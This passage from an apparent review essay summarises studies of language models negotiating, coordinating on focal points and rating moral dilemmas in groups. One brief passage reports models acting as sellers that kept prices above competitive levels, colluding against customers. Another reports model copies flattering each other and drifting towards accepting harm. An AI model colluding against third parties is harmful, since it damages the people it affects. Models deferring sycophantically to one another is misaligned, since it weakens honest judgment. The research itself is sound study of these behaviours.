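| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 34.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 31.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 21.9% | 52.5% |

When conflict was highest, copies that couldn't communicate earned an average of 18 per cent of the greatest possible total, while copies that could communicate earned 63 per cent. Even with communication, they reached the greatest possible total in only about a third of rounds.

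One reason was that models often defaulted to an equal split. Suppose there are 4 units of wood and 4 of stone, and each model has a project that needs 3 wood and 2 stone. If they split everything equally, neither can finish. If one takes what it needs, it earns 50 points. Taking turns over several rounds would give them the greatest total and equal earnings, but they have to trust each other to do it. The models also stuck to early proposals and lost track of what they had promised.

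Sharing the same training did not help models manage conflict. When their goals conflicted most, two copies of a model asked for too much in 23 to 39 per cent of rounds, compared with about 11 per cent for the best pair of different models. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict. Copies may make the same demand at once, like the two identical agents in Regan's example, who succeed only if they act differently. Mixed pairs wasted less than pairs of copies, but they did not generally reach the greatest total more often.

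Other comparisons suggest that language models are more accommodating than people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and statistical programs in a trading game under identical conditions. The programs bargained hard and rejected many offers. People made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the language models made cautious offers and accepted most of what others proposed. Total gains could be similar despite these differences, so a high total alone isn't evidence that anyone was trying to maximise it.

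*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects 15 comparisons between language models and people, or between models and theory. In one, the early model GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas played once, against 37 per cent for people. The review takes some of its figures second-hand, including these, so they are only a rough guide. It also lists a study in which models that reasoned better came closer to the selfish solution of the ultimatum game, where the proposer keeps almost everything. If that pattern is general, later models may be less generous than early ones.

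In another study on the list, models acting as competing sellers kept prices and profits above the competitive level. They cooperated at their customers' expense, as Ann and Ben could at Cleo's.

### Guessing what another model will choose

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied focal points without negotiation. They gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Success depended only on matching another player's answer. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would match, adjusted for the number of options.

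When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations that the models often missed, and the models tended to choose options near the middle of the list. When told to choose what was most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly long justifications and then picked the first option in a list whose order the researchers had shuffled.

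Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less. Such matching doesn't require shared concern for anyone's interests. Two copies may both answer "Eiffel Tower" because the same training made it prominent, even if one wants to preserve forests and the other wants to build factories. Two agents with identical values can also fail to match if different things stand out to them. Aharon and colleagues point out that a single focal point may not exist in that case.

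The researchers also tried a game in which interests partly conflict. Two players see disks on a board and separately assign each disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The researchers matched two sizes of the open-weight model GPT-oss with the recorded choices of university students.

| Model and instruction | Average for the human | Average for the model | Sum |
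|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no special instruction | 18.81 | 28.47 | 47.28 |
| Larger model, no special instruction | 32.03 | 28.53 | 60.56 |
| Larger model, told to be greedy | 31.51 | 27.32 | 58.83 |
| Larger model, told to be cooperative | 32.89 | 29.10 | 61.99 |

The larger model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. It earned less when the researchers told it to be greedy than when they told it to cooperate, because claiming the same disk reduces both players' earnings.

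The sums are higher when the players agree more often, but the players could not have decided who gets each disk just by aiming for the greatest total. Each disk is worth the same to either player, so all 1,024 ways of assigning ten disks without a dispute have the same total. Perfect altruists would need another cue, such as distance, just as they would when dividing $100.

### Groups of models and harm to a minority

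Discussion might also move agents towards the greatest total. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the sake of others. Each model gave ratings alone, and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed the case for six rounds and tried to agree.

Groups of models gave higher ratings than single models in dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not shift significantly in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

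A higher rating can come from the impartiality that perfect altruism requires or from a greater willingness to use harm as a means. On questions that separate the two, five of the six models clearly became more willing to use harm. Keshmirian and colleagues also report an overall increase in impartiality, but their estimates for the individual models are mostly negative, so the experiment is weak evidence that discussion makes models more altruistic.

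Some of the shift may come from models deferring to each other. In one published discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent who must choose which of two children will die, or else lose both. Neither copy had any interest of its own to defend. The first began with a rating of 2 out of 7 and the second with 3. Each praised the other's points and raised its rating a little at a time until both reached 5.

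Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. According to one study that Keshmirian and colleagues review, this is because groups pay more attention to consequences. In another, people who discussed how to divide limited resources moved towards helping the least well-off. Much as in the veil experiments, people favoured the greater number in life-and-death dilemmas but paid more attention to the worst-off when dividing resources.

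Copies discussing a stranger's dilemma also differ from bargainers because none of them stands to lose anything from the decision. A closer test would give each agent a goal that the others don't share, let the agents discuss which rule to use, and then apply the result to them. Yao's models had such goals and negotiated over resources, but nobody asked them to choose a rule. Stastny's agents followed different rules and could not discuss them.
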